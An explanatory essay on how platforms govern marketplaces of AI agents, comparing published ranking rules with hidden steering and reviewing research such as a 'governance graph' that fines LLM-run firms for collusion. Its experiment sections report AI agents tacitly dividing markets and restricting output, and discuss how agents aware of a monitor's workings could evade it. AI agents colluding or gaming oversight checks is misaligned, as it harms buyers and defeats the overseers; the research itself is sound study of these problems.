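# Public Rules or Undisclosed Steering: How Platforms Should Govern Markets of AI Agents

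## How a platform steers a market of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a person or firm, for example by searching, negotiating, pricing or buying. An agent marketplace is a platform where these agents buy, sell or do both. Its operator decides which offers appear and in what order (ranking), and which seller, agent or venue receives a request (routing). Steering is any use of ranking, routing, labels or defaults to change who trades with whom.

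Some steering is unavoidable, because a platform has to put one offer first. It can steer by public rules, which participants can read before they act and which the platform must then follow. Or it can use undisclosed steering, where it hides the criteria, the weights or the fact that it is steering. This is called a "hidden nudge" in the debate over how to govern these markets.

Transaction costs are the labour of finding prices, haggling over terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents can do this labour at very low marginal cost. People mostly use agents for the sake of the purchase, and many will accept a slightly worse choice if it saves them enough effort. A shopper who delegates to save effort is unlikely to check what the agent left out. Because agents cost so little to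 run, they also cause crowding. Job applications now take so little effort to write that many firms report several times as many as before. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to crowding with fees, limits and identity checks, so an operator can have honest reasons to intervene as well as profitable ones.

### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent for trail running shoes under $150. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for millions of merchants, offers a product search built for such agents. A reader can trace most of the request's path in Shopify's developer guide, *Global Catalog MCP*.

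A platform's earliest and bluntest way to steer a market of AI agents is to control which agents it admits. Every request an agent sends to Shopify includes a link to the agent's profile, a file listing the functions the agent supports, and the tools Shopify returns depend on that file.

Products must also be admitted to the market, and Shopify admits only those that meet its eligibility requirements. In a developer-forum thread, *Merchant products no longer appearing in Shopify Catalog API*, an agency working for a French merchant reported that searches that had found the merchant's goods a few weeks earlier now returned no results, although the shop was active and the goods were in stock. Whatever the cause, a merchant in that position cannot tell a technical fault from a demotion.

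Next the agent sends its search terms, a price ceiling, a destination and perhaps a line about the buyer's purpose. The platform filters the products, using some filters set by the agent and some defaults. By default, it leaves out out-of-stock items and returns ten products, but the agent can ask to include out-of-stock items or to see up to fifty products. An agent that doesn't request more than ten won't see the product ranked eleventh, so that product's seller might call the default page size steering, though few other people would.

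Then the platform ranks what is left, and experiments have found that position influences AI buyers as well as human ones. Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements* describes an invitation-only preview of a scheme that mixes paid offers into the ranked results if the agent's developer opts in. The developer earns 0.3% of the resulting sales, and more if a merchant adds to the commission. The developer may therefore have a financial stake in the choice, even when the shopper regards the agent as neutral.

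Shopify's ranked results come with labels. Shopify generates or enriches some of the text that the agent reads, including product descriptions, "top features" and "unique selling points", and warns developers not to treat it as the merchant's own words. A promoted offer carries a mark with its commission rate. The agent's software can read that mark, but the shopper depends on the developer to disclose it. Shopify tells developers to disclose the payment but lets them choose the wording.

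In a catalogue, sellers respond to the platform through their posted prices. Where sellers have their own agents, those agents can bid or haggle, and the platform decides what they learn about one another. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI agents bid for small tasks. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, without changing the ranking, the agents undercut one another, prices kept falling, and the agents spent less time training to improve their skills.

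Each Shopify offer has an order link that normally leads to the merchant's own store. If the merchant is paying extra commission, the link leads instead to Shop, Shopify's own shopping service. The developer collects the higher rate only if the buyer completes the purchase there, and so has a financial reason to route orders through Shop.

Payment comes last. Walmart planned to let customers cap an agent's spending, at $50 or $100 for example, without showing the agent a card number (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*). Payment can also affect ranking. When OpenAI launched purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said the merchant's fee did not affect results, but it listed use of its Instant Checkout among the factors for choosing between merchants selling the same product, according to Fortune (2025).

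The shopper sees a short list and a sentence of explanation. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026) points out that the shopper cannot see which products the agent dropped, or tell whether the top offer is there because of its quality or because the seller paid.

### Whose agent it is

How much of this a platform controls depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user takes from shop to shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform provides to its visitors. A platform can steer a bring-your-own agent only through what it shows the agent and how well it lets the agent connect. With a bowling-shoe agent, it also controls the instructions, the defaults and the range of shops the agent considers. A bowling-shoe agent requires little effort from the user and can draw on data unavailable to outsiders.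 A platform that admits outside agents gives up chances to steer buyers towards its preferred options, and Shahidi and colleagues think some platforms may eventually refuse access to any agent but their own.

A theoretical prediction from 2025 is that rational agents will mostly ignore the nudges that work on people, and that platforms will look for new ones that work on agents. This prediction needs testing.

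It also matters whether the agent buys or only advises. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which an assistant correctly picks the two best products for each shopper, yet some shoppers end up worse off. The price of the best product stands out next to a slightly worse, cheaper one, so some people switch to the cheaper product and lose more in quality than they save. An agent that selects the product itself avoids this mistake, although sellers then adjust their prices. A platform can therefore steer advice through its choice of the second product, even when it ranks every product correctly.

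### A boost that reverses the order

The scoring rule in the simulation by Chiu and colleagues is simple enough to work by hand. It gives price a weight of 0.4 and reputation, which stands in for quality, a weight of 0.6:

score = quality^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4

Chiu and colleagues add random noise to the scores to represent clients' whims, but the example below omits this noise. The buyer's budget is $100. The platform publishes the rule, then secretly multiplies B's score by 1.15.

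| Offer | Quality | Price | Score under the published rule | Score after the boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | $80 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.70 | $70 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

A wins under the published rule but loses after B's score is boosted by 15 per cent. Because price carries a weight of only 0.4, B would have had to cut its price from $70 to about $49 to gain as much. A's agent sees only that it lost. If it trusts the published rule, it may conclude that $80 was too much, and it would have to drop its price to just under $72 to win again.

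A platform may do this because B is its own product or earns it a higher fee. This is called self-preferencing, and a supermarket does it when it puts its own cereal at eye level. The platform may also suspect A of gaming, which means raising a score under a rule without improving what the rule is meant to measure. A restaurant does this when it gives a free dessert for every five-star review. Or the platform may want to break up tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can do this by reading each other's signs. Neither cuts its price because the other would match the cut within the hour. Giving extra visibility to whichever station cuts first could make cutting worthwhile.

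The multiplier is 1.15 in every case, so a seller who sees only the final order cannot tell which motive the platform had for applying it. Much of the dispute over undisclosed steering is about this uncertainty.

### Disclosure and commitment

Whether participants know a platform's rule is a separate question from whether the platform has committed to it, though the debate tends to conflate the two. A platform commits by binding itself in advance, whether or not it publishes every detail. A rule can be public or undisclosed, and in either case the platform may or may not have committed to it.

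| | The platform has committed itself | The platform can change course at will |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants know the rule** | A public tender that states its weights in advance and must apply them | ChatGPT's ranking of merchants, with listed factors that OpenAI expects to change |
| **Participants do not know the rule** | A platform that lodges its exact weights with an outside auditor before trading opens and may not alter them unilaterally | Instacart's price tests, which showed shoppers different prices for the same eggs |

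The auditor example is imaginary, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service, varied prices rather than rankings. Manchon and co-authors recount that volunteers buying the same dozen eggs from one shop in Washington were shown four different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart described the price tests as limited and randomised, and ended them within two weeks of the findings being published.

ChatGPT's record shows that disclosing ranking criteria does little to help sellers if the platform doesn't commit to keeping them. Search Engine Land reported that at one stage outside data providers largely set the order of merchants, and ChatGPT did not re-rank them by price, shipping or returns policy. By September 2025, the ranking took account of price and Instant Checkout. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker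 or primary seller, and adds, "We expect this to evolve". OpenAI published its criteria each time, but a merchant who adopted Instant Checkout in 2025 to improve its rank had no promise that it would remain a factor.

If a platform commits to how it will steer the market but keeps that commitment secret, nobody can rely on it without an audit, in which someone other than the platform's operators tests or inspects how the steering works and whom it favours.

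Disclosure also comes in degrees. A platform can publish any of the following, and the law in some places already requires part of it:

1. The aim of the ranking. OpenAI's claim at the 2025 launch that results were "ranked purely on relevance to the user" is of this kind. It gives a seller almost nothing to act on.
2. The factors that count, such as price or availability.
3. The weights on those factors. With these and the formula, a seller's agent can calculate exactly what a price cut will buy, and so can an agent looking for the cheapest way to cheat.
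4. Changes to the rule, ideally before they take effect.
5. The reason for a single decision, for example why one offer came third on a given afternoon. A platform can give this to the affected seller alone and keep the general formula private.

### What exists in late 2026

Shopping agents are widely sold but still do little of the world's shopping. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reported that Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, fifteen trips each, and only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. AI assistants account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic, and 23% of adults trust AI to handle a transaction for them. Use is growing very fast from this small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found that agents completed 197 times as many orders around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season,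 counting only merchants in the fraud-prevention company's own network.

Retailers differ in how much they let outside AI agents do. Amazon blocks them while it builds its own, QVC lets them complete purchases, and the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. In October Walmart also announced a gateway for outside agents, which EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) describes as a trial version for companies and developers.

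Courts are still deciding whether platforms may shut agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and won an order blocking it. An appeals court vacated that order in August 2026, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, but the case continues. Meanwhile, Amazon's own agent reaches beyond Amazon's store through the Shop Direct programme, which lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, according to company figures cited by Guo and colleagues.

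Labour markets in which agents hire agents are less developed. Chiu and colleagues point to online marketplaces where software can already find, select and dispatch other agents, but their own findings come from simulation. Unlike a human worker, an AI agent can take many jobs at once, so the agents with the best reputations can take most of the work. How a platform sorts jobs into categories can affect who gets hired. In simulations where agents acted at random, inequality (on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares) fell from 0.70 with a single type of job to 0.24 with 64 types and a separate reputation for each.

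Most of these systems need a common protocol, and two open ones compete for that role. In January 2026, Google unveiled the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), developed with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others (Modern Retail, 2026). It covers product discovery, checkout, orders and after-sales service. OpenAI promotes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which covers product feeds, discovery, checkout and payment. On Forter's network, 20% of agents' orders in the week of Black Friday went through a commerce protocol.

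Both protocols standardise how agents identify themselves, search, order and pay, but leave ranking to each operator. UCP's *Catalog Search Capability* specifies what a search request may contain, how price filters work, and how results are divided into pages. It recommends ten results per page and allows a business to return fewer. It has no rule on how to order the results and no requirement to explain the order. Shopify's promoted placements, including paid offers, conform to the UCP catalogue specification. OpenAI lists its factors for ordering merchants on a help page, which it can change at any time.

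## The case for public rules

People who favour public rules want a platform to publish its rule and then stick to it. OpenAI did only the first when it listed Instant Checkout as a ranking factor.

Seller A lost to the hidden boost for seller B. If the platform had published the boost, A's agent could have worked out in advance whether to cut its price or spend the money on quality instead. It could also have checked the result afterwards. If B had received the boost without qualifying for it, A would have had a precise complaint, unlike the French merchant missing from Shopify's search. Outsiders with access to the same prices and quality scores could also recompute the ranking and catch the platform breaking its own rule.

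Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that explicit rules make a large market easier to check. Two agents that behave well separately may still collude when they meet, so an inspector who examines the agents has to examine them in pairs, and 100 agents make 4,950 pairs. The inspector could instead examine the rules once and then track only the conduct of the 100 agents. This saves work only if the rules catch misconduct no matter which agents commit it, and someone has to test whether they do.

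### The publicity test

Another argument is moral and comes from the literature on nudges. A nudge steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. The legal scholar Sunstein includes private initiatives as well as government ones, so a shop's default sort order counts as a nudge.

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. It requires a government to reject any policy that it could not, or would not, openly justify to its citizens. They give the practical reason that disclosing such a policy would embarrass the government, or worse, but they consider it more important that a government respect the people it governs.

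A platform could comfortably tell sellers that it demotes shops that buy reviews, but it would find it much harder to announce that it ranks its own products above better ones while telling buyers that it ranks by quality. Asking whether a platform could announce a rule therefore helps separate some motives that sellers can't distinguish by looking at the final ranking.

However, a platform can pass the publicity test without publishing anything. It only has to be able to defend its policy, and a platform that demotes review-buyers can also defend keeping its detection method secret. Immanuel Kant's older version of the test has the same gap. It condemns a principle of action that "I cannot divulge without defeating my own purpose", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the test is hypothetical. It refers to an ideal, rational public and does not necessarily require actual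 publicity. The publicity test therefore rules out some reasons for steering but allows many secret methods.

### Designing the market in advance

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* for settling the rules early. They classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily their problems can spread to the human economy. On the present course, they expect an economy that nobody designed and whose problems spread easily. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often cannot supervise the trading as it happens, and the guardrails have to be in place beforehand. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading.

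More capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals for their users. To make this fairer, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency and letting the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that nobody should end up preferring another user's bundle of resources to their own. They concede that a more capable agent may still bid better with the same budget.

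Other proposals concern trust. A marketplace could give a seller a signed digital credential for its completed orders, which later buyers could verify. Open standards would let agents deal with one another across platforms. Oversight would have three tiers. Software would monitor trading, a second automated layer could freeze a transaction while it gathers evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases. All three would use records that nobody can alter. Tomašev and colleagues want to start with small supervised pilots, for instance on a university campus's energy grid.

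Three months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed more ways to enforce the rules. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would deposit a sum that it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity crosses a danger threshold.

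These are designs rather than empirical results. Tomašev and colleagues would let all participating agents know their obligations but, to prevent gaming, would withhold from them the market's internal architecture, its monitoring systems and the specifics of oversight.

### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) implemented part of this programme in software. Their experiment, *Institutional AI*, is a companion to the paper by Pierucci and colleagues and shares its main title. They built what they call a governance graph, a map of the standings a firm can have in a market and the permitted moves between them.

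The graph is part of a manifest, a machine-readable file that the software issues before the firms make their first decision. The manifest contains the permitted moves, the procedure for choosing between them, the fines and the ways to recover. Every rule ends in an "or else". For example, one rule obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently, or else move from Active to Warning when there is evidence of collusion. Pierucci and colleagues use the "or else" to distinguish rules from norms, and they class instructions in an agent's prompt as norms.

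A program called the Oracle checks market data against fixed thresholds, without using an AI model. It looks for firms that change their output in step, firms whose outputs stay unusually close together, a firm that dominates a product, and a firm that specialises heavily in one product. When the data cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.

A second program, the Controller, carries out the penalty. It can make only the moves listed in the manifest, and only if the firm's current standing and any waiting period allow them.

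| Standing | Consequence | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The firm trades normally | – |
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | The firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200 | A clean record, or credits for good conduct |
| Suspended | The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

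A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market becomes less divided. It can hold up to three credits, and spending one lowers its fine by a level. A firm that recovers this way briefly holds a fifth standing, Credited. A firm gets no relief while market concentration, measured as the sum of the firms' squared market shares, exceeds 0.65. This sum is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm has it all.

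The software records each move it allows or blocks in a log that it can add to but not edit. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so any change to the rules would change the fingerprint. An auditor can replay the log against the manifest and find any penalty that the rules did not allow. This strongly commits the operator to the rules if someone outside the platform has kept a copy of the original fingerprint. Otherwise, the operator could replace the manifest and the log together without detection.

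The design is weaker on contestability. A firm can recover by changing its output, but it cannot appeal on the grounds that the Oracle misread its conduct.

The number of steps in a penalty ladder is a matter of judgement. Pierucci and colleagues describe a two-step version, in which a firm is either active or suspended. This is very easy to understand, but a firm could be punished as severely for a minor pricing anomaly as for systematic manipulation. More steps make penalties more proportionate, but they also give agents more to learn and auditors more to check.

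### When a penalty deters

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues multiply the penalty for collusion by the chance that the firm incurs it, because detection is uncertain. If detection were certain, any penalty larger than the gain would deter collusion.

Let π_C be a firm's expected profit per round when it colludes and π_N its profit when it competes. Let p be the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, and S the expected cost of that penalty, including any profit lost during a suspension. A colluding firm can expect π_C − pS, while a competing firm earns π_N. Collusion stops paying when

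π_C − pS ≤ π_N

which rearranges to

pS ≥ π_C − π_N = Δπ

where Δπ is the gain from collusion. If that gain is 20 and the penalty is 100, then p must be at least 20 ÷ 100, so the Oracle has to catch collusion at least one time in five. If it catches only one case in ten, the penalty has to rise to 200.

The gain and the chance of detection must be measured over the same period. If the operator checks only every third round, a firm gains 60 between checks, and a penalty of 100 deters it only if the check succeeds at least three times in five.

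The condition does not require a firm to care about the rule. This is a large part of its appeal for governing AI agents, whose motives are hard to inspect. But it does not require publication either. A firm responds to what it believes p and S are. It can form accurate beliefs from a published rule before its first offence, or more slowly from a series of fines. Publication can also lower p, because a firm that knows exactly how the Oracle works can look for ways around it.

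### The market in the experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their test in a market where AI agents had already divided the trade between them without being told to. The market comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) and has two firms, each run by an AI model, that sell two goods, A and B. In the main version, one firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Each round, both firms choose how much of each good to produce. The price of each good is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on sale.

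The firms cannot message each other. They see up to 15 rounds of past market data and write plans and insights for their own later use. The game lasts 50 rounds, but the firms do not know that, so they cannot plan to cheat in the last one.

In the competitive equilibrium, both firms sell both goods at about $63 each, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead collude, each making 60 units of the good it produces more cheaply and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, a gain of about $356. A firm could earn another $200 in a single round by selling in its rival's market again, but the rival could retaliate.

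The governance graph's fines deter a firm if it expects to lose more in fines than that gain. Counting only a single round's fine, the top rate takes the whole $1,800, which is enough to deter a firm that expects to be fined in about one round in five. At the lowest rate the fine is $630, so the firm would have to expect it in more than half of all rounds to be deterred.

Lin and colleagues describe a run with GPT-4.1 in which each firm ended up with the whole market for one good. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Neither firm returned to the market it had left. Of the six models they tested, many divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

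### Fines against instructions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion, market division and output restriction. The ban mentioned possible monitoring but carried no penalties. In the third, the governance graph operated and each firm received a notice about its standing every round.

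The evidence comes from AI agents in a simulated market. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models from 2025, in three matched pairs and three mixed pairs. With 15 runs for each pair, each regime had 90 runs. Each run received a grade from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels.

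| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All runs: mean tier** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **All runs: severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Grok-4 Fast, mean tier | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, mean tier | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mean tier | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, mean tier | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Grok-4 Fast, mean tier | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
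| Grok-4 Fast with GPT-5 Mini, mean tier | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The written ban gave no reliable improvement. It seemed to help when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more with the ban than without it. The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If the regimes made no difference, a result this uniform would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

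The tiers measure how the firms split the market, not what buyers paid. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents in the original version of Lin's experiment often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The grading scheme counts that split as severe collusion, but it puts 85 units of each good on sale and lowers the price to $57.50, which is below the competitive price. Total profits were 16% lower under the governance graph than with no governance, but fines account for some of that fall. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement reduced market division, but much weaker evidence that buyers gained from it.

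### How much of the rule the firms saw

This experiment shows that enforcement works better than instruction, but it doesn't show whether publishing the rule contributed, because no regime imposed the same penalties in secret. To separate the effect of publication from that of the penalties, someone would have to run the same fines with the full manifest in the prompt, with only the notices, and with silent deductions from profit.

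The firms did not see the manifest. The notices they received named the kinds of conduct under watch, mentioned possible fines and suspension, and gave each firm's standing, its rival's standing and its progress towards relief. Once a firm was paying fines, it also saw its current rate, its latest fine and its running total. The firms did not see the Oracle's thresholds, the full schedule of fines or the 0.65 limit for relief. An auditor with the manifest could have read the whole rule, but the firms knew only which factors counted, not the exact tests. For them, the rule was closer to a public rule with secret details than to a fully public one.

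The notices also included advice to "diversify across commodities", and specialisation is one of the two things the tiers measure. The written ban had forbidden specialisation too, with little effect, so the advice alone probably does not explain the improvement. But advice repeated every round, next to a growing total of fines, may work better than a fixed paragraph. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

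The enforcement record is another reason for doubt. A rule that deters firms in advance should seldom need enforcing. In 90 governed runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Only nine runs had no enforcement, and in the rest the first sanction took effect around round five on average. It looks more like firms were learning from penalties than planning around a rule they had read.

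The evidence does support one part of the case for public rules, that they can restrain the enforcer as well as the firms. The Controller turned down 244 requests for suspension because the firms' conduct had not met the condition in the manifest. Whether the rule would restrain a company that enforced it and had money at stake depends on who controls the software.

Other work also suggests that enforcement reduces collusion, but it does not isolate the effect of publishing the rules. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes an auction experiment in which regulatory oversight reduced collusion, whereas pressure from an authority figure increased it. Few studies observe such agents trading together in a live market. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) adds that interventions of this kind, including the governance graph, act on collusion while it is forming.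 Published, escalating penalties might be less effective against firms that have been colluding for months.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) comes closest to the missing secret regime, because its pricing agents faced a hidden regulator with an undisclosed penalty formula. A keyword search of the agents' written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator, though it could have missed suspicions expressed in other words. When the agents wrote about "penalties", they mostly meant the sales they would lose by pricing above a competitor. If they did not notice the regulator, each fine was an unexplained loss to them, and they could easily have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Seller A's agent would make a similar mistake if it blamed its price for a defeat that the platform had arranged.

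## The case for undisclosed steering

Seller A's agent could not tell why it had lost, which supporters of public rules count as a harm. Supporters of undisclosed steering can count it as an advantage, because a seller that can't work out how a platform ranks offers can't plan around the ranking.

Platforms seldom argue for complete secrecy. Google's *Algorithms* (2021), a response to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, accepts that businesses and consumers benefit from knowing the main criteria behind a ranking, but Google wants to keep secret how it measures those criteria. Google's evidence comes from web search rather than AI agents, though many businesses also compete there for position on a page that somebody else controls.

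### Manipulation

Google separates a ranking's main parameters, such as the relevance of a page, from the "proxy signals" that stand in for them. Software can't directly observe whether a page is useful, so it measures something that tends to go with usefulness. PageRank, one of Google's signals, is based on how many other sites link to a page and how good those sites are. Google disclosed that it used this signal, and some site owners began buying or swapping links. Their pages could then rank higher without getting any better, at the expense of honest sites.

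Google concludes that a platform should name its parameters but keep its signals secret. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation is compatible with this approach. It only requires platforms to disclose the main parameters, and its preamble says they should remain able to act against manipulation.

The same distinction applies to a market of AI agents. A platform can safely announce that it rewards fast delivery. But if it also announces that it measures speed by counting parcels marked as dispatched within 24 hours, a seller's agent can mark every parcel as dispatched as soon as the order arrives.

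Many people who raise search rankings for a living seem to share Google's view. Search Engine Roundtable's *Most SEOs Think 100% Google Algorithm Transparency Would Lead To Worse Search* (2022) reported a Twitter poll in which about 80% of more than 400 respondents expected full transparency to make Google's results worse. The poll is weak evidence because respondents chose whether to answer, and search consultants can charge more for advice while the rules stay obscure.

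PageRank shows that publishing a signal can invite gaming, but does not show that hiding the signal prevents it. A platform can also choose signals that are harder to fake. According to a document on the US Department of Justice website, Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate.

### Speed

In 2019 Google ran 464,065 experiments on its search engine and made more than 3,620 changes as a result, or about ten a day. Fewer than one experiment in a hundred led to a change. Google usually begins a live test with about 0.1% of users. If it had to publish each variation before testing it, it would publish many rules it never adopted. Site owners who knew what Google was testing could also adjust their sites in response and distort the results.

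Google gives site owners advance notice of some changes, including six months for its Speed Update and at least as long for a "page experience" signal. Notice is useful when honest businesses need time to prepare, but waiting six months to act on a newly discovered fraud would let it continue for that long. AI agents make the problem worse, because a seller's agent could rewrite thousands of listings before a platform had finished drafting an amendment to its rules.

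This is a good argument for letting a platform act before it explains itself, at least against abuse that nobody foresaw. A public rule can work just as quickly against foreseen abuse. The governance graph fined firms within a few rounds, under penalties fixed before trading began. An emergency also doesn't justify permanent silence. A platform can often disclose that it has closed a loophole, although too detailed an announcement may show cheats what to try next.

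### Trade secrets

A good ranking method is expensive to develop, and competitors could copy a published one for almost nothing. Google makes a similar argument about its records of users' searches and clicks. It says that if it had to share them, rivals could clone its results, and nobody would have much reason to invest in better ones. Google quotes a competitor, Mojeek, which feared that search engines would end up "all offering the same service but under different banners". Mojeek has its own interest, since it wants more search engines to build independent indexes.

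Sharing those records with rivals would reveal far more than telling a seller which factors count, or why its offer fell from second place to ninth. Hiding the signals may also protect less than it seems to. According to the Justice Department document, a competitor could come close to Google without obtaining its ranking signals.

Trade secrecy is a much better reason not to publish a ranking method than to refuse inspection, because an expert bound to confidentiality can check the method without revealing it to competitors. Google faced this issue in a long-running case brought by Foundem, a price-comparison site that accused it of favouring advertisers in its ordinary results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not Going To Happen* (2020) reported that a UK judge gave Google a choice between letting an independent expert read its ranking documents and withdrawing the evidence that relied on them.

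### Keeping honest sellers uncertain

A platform might want to withhold information from honest sellers as well as from cheats and copycats. In *Information Disclosure and Promotion Policy Design for Platforms*, Gur, Macnamara and colleagues (2019) argue that buyers can gain when an honest seller doesn't know how much promotion is worth. Their evidence is a mathematical model that doesn't include AI agents or data from a real market.

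The motivating example is Amazon. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon gives one of them the "Buy Now" button and lists the others less visibly. Amazon's *How pricing mechanisms help customers find great deals and benefit selling partners* lists price, shipping costs, delivery speed "and many more" as factors in choosing this Featured Offer. Amazon also announces some changes, and its *Updates to Featured Offer eligibility requirements* told sellers that it would begin dropping a preliminary test of seller performance in July 2026. Sellers therefore know roughly what wins the button, but not how many extra sales it will bring.

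How large a price cut promotion is worth to a seller depends on how patient buyers are. In the model, an impatient buyer considers only the promoted offer, and a patient buyer looks at all of them. Promotion is worth a large price cut if most buyers are impatient. If most are patient, the seller can ignore the platform, charge more and still reach most of the market. The platform knows the share of each type from browsing data, but the seller does not.

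### A seller that charges $6 or $10

Suppose a seller has no costs, and the platform promotes it only at a price of $6. At $6 everybody buys. At $10 the seller loses its promotion and sells only to patient buyers, all of whom still buy. Patient buyers make up either 80% or 20% of the market, and the seller thinks the two equally likely. Its revenue per visitor is:

| | 80% patient | 20% patient | Expected, if the seller doesn't know |
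|---|---|---|---|
| **Charge $10, no promotion** | $8 | $2 | $5 |
| **Charge $6, promoted** | $6 | $6 | $6 |

If the platform discloses the share, the seller charges $10 in the patient market and $6 in the impatient one. If the platform does not disclose it, the seller always charges $6, because that is more than the $5 it would expect to earn by charging $10. Each patient buyer in the patient market therefore pays $4 less without disclosure.

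The seller can't tell from its sales at $6 which market it is in, because everybody buys in both. In real markets it usually could, because patient buyers compare offers and are less likely to choose this seller. Suppose that, at the promoted price, every impatient buyer who sees the offer takes it but only half of the patient buyers do. With constant promotion, the seller makes 60 sales per 100 visitors in the patient market (20 to impatient buyers and 40 to patient ones) and 90 in the impatient market (80 and 10), so it could soon tell which market it was in.

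The platform can stop this with what Gur and colleagues call a confounding promotion policy. The policy makes the chance of a sale the same in both markets, so the seller's sales carry no information about the share:

impatient share × promotion rate × 1 + patient share × 0.5 = 0.6

In the impatient market this becomes 0.8 × promotion rate + 0.1 = 0.6, which gives a promotion rate of 62.5%. The platform shows the seller's offer to 50 of the 80 impatient buyers and a rival's offer to the other 30. Sales fall from 90 to 60, and the seller can no longer tell the markets apart. If the rival's offer is worse, the undisclosed steering harms those 30 buyers. Buyers as a group can still benefit if they gain more from lower prices than they lose from being diverted.

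This works only if the seller can't see when it is being promoted. In *On the Disclosure of Promotion Value in Platforms with Learning Sellers*, a version of the same work, Gur, Macnamara and Saban (2020) therefore advise a platform that wants to maximise consumer surplus to hide its individual promotion decisions from sellers.

### One day at $10

An obvious solution for the seller in the table is to charge $10 for a day and count its sales. A few hundred visitors would almost certainly be enough to tell whether 80% or 20% of them buy at that price.

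The experiment costs an expected $1 per visitor, the difference between $6 and $5. Half the time, the seller discovers a patient market and earns $8 per visitor from then on instead of $6. The other half of the time, it goes back to earning $6. The expected gain is therefore $1 per visitor on every later day. With steady traffic, that gain covers the cost of the experiment by the end of the next day.

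*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes each price set by a seller who is unsure of demand as a trade-off between learning and earning. Pricing software can try a different price with very little effort, so a secret that depends on sellers never doing so looks fragile.

Part of the model does depend on the seller never giving up money to learn something. Gur and colleagues first work out the best a platform can do against a "myopic" seller, one that updates its beliefs but always charges whatever earns most today. They acknowledge that if a seller did experiment and learned the share, buyers' long-run gains would return to their level under honest disclosure.

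Their equilibrium result does not assume that the seller is reluctant to experiment. The seller is free to try other prices but chooses not to, because the platform has made the resulting information worthless. If the seller departs from the expected price, the platform changes the terms of promotion so that the seller earns only what it could have earned from patient buyers alone.

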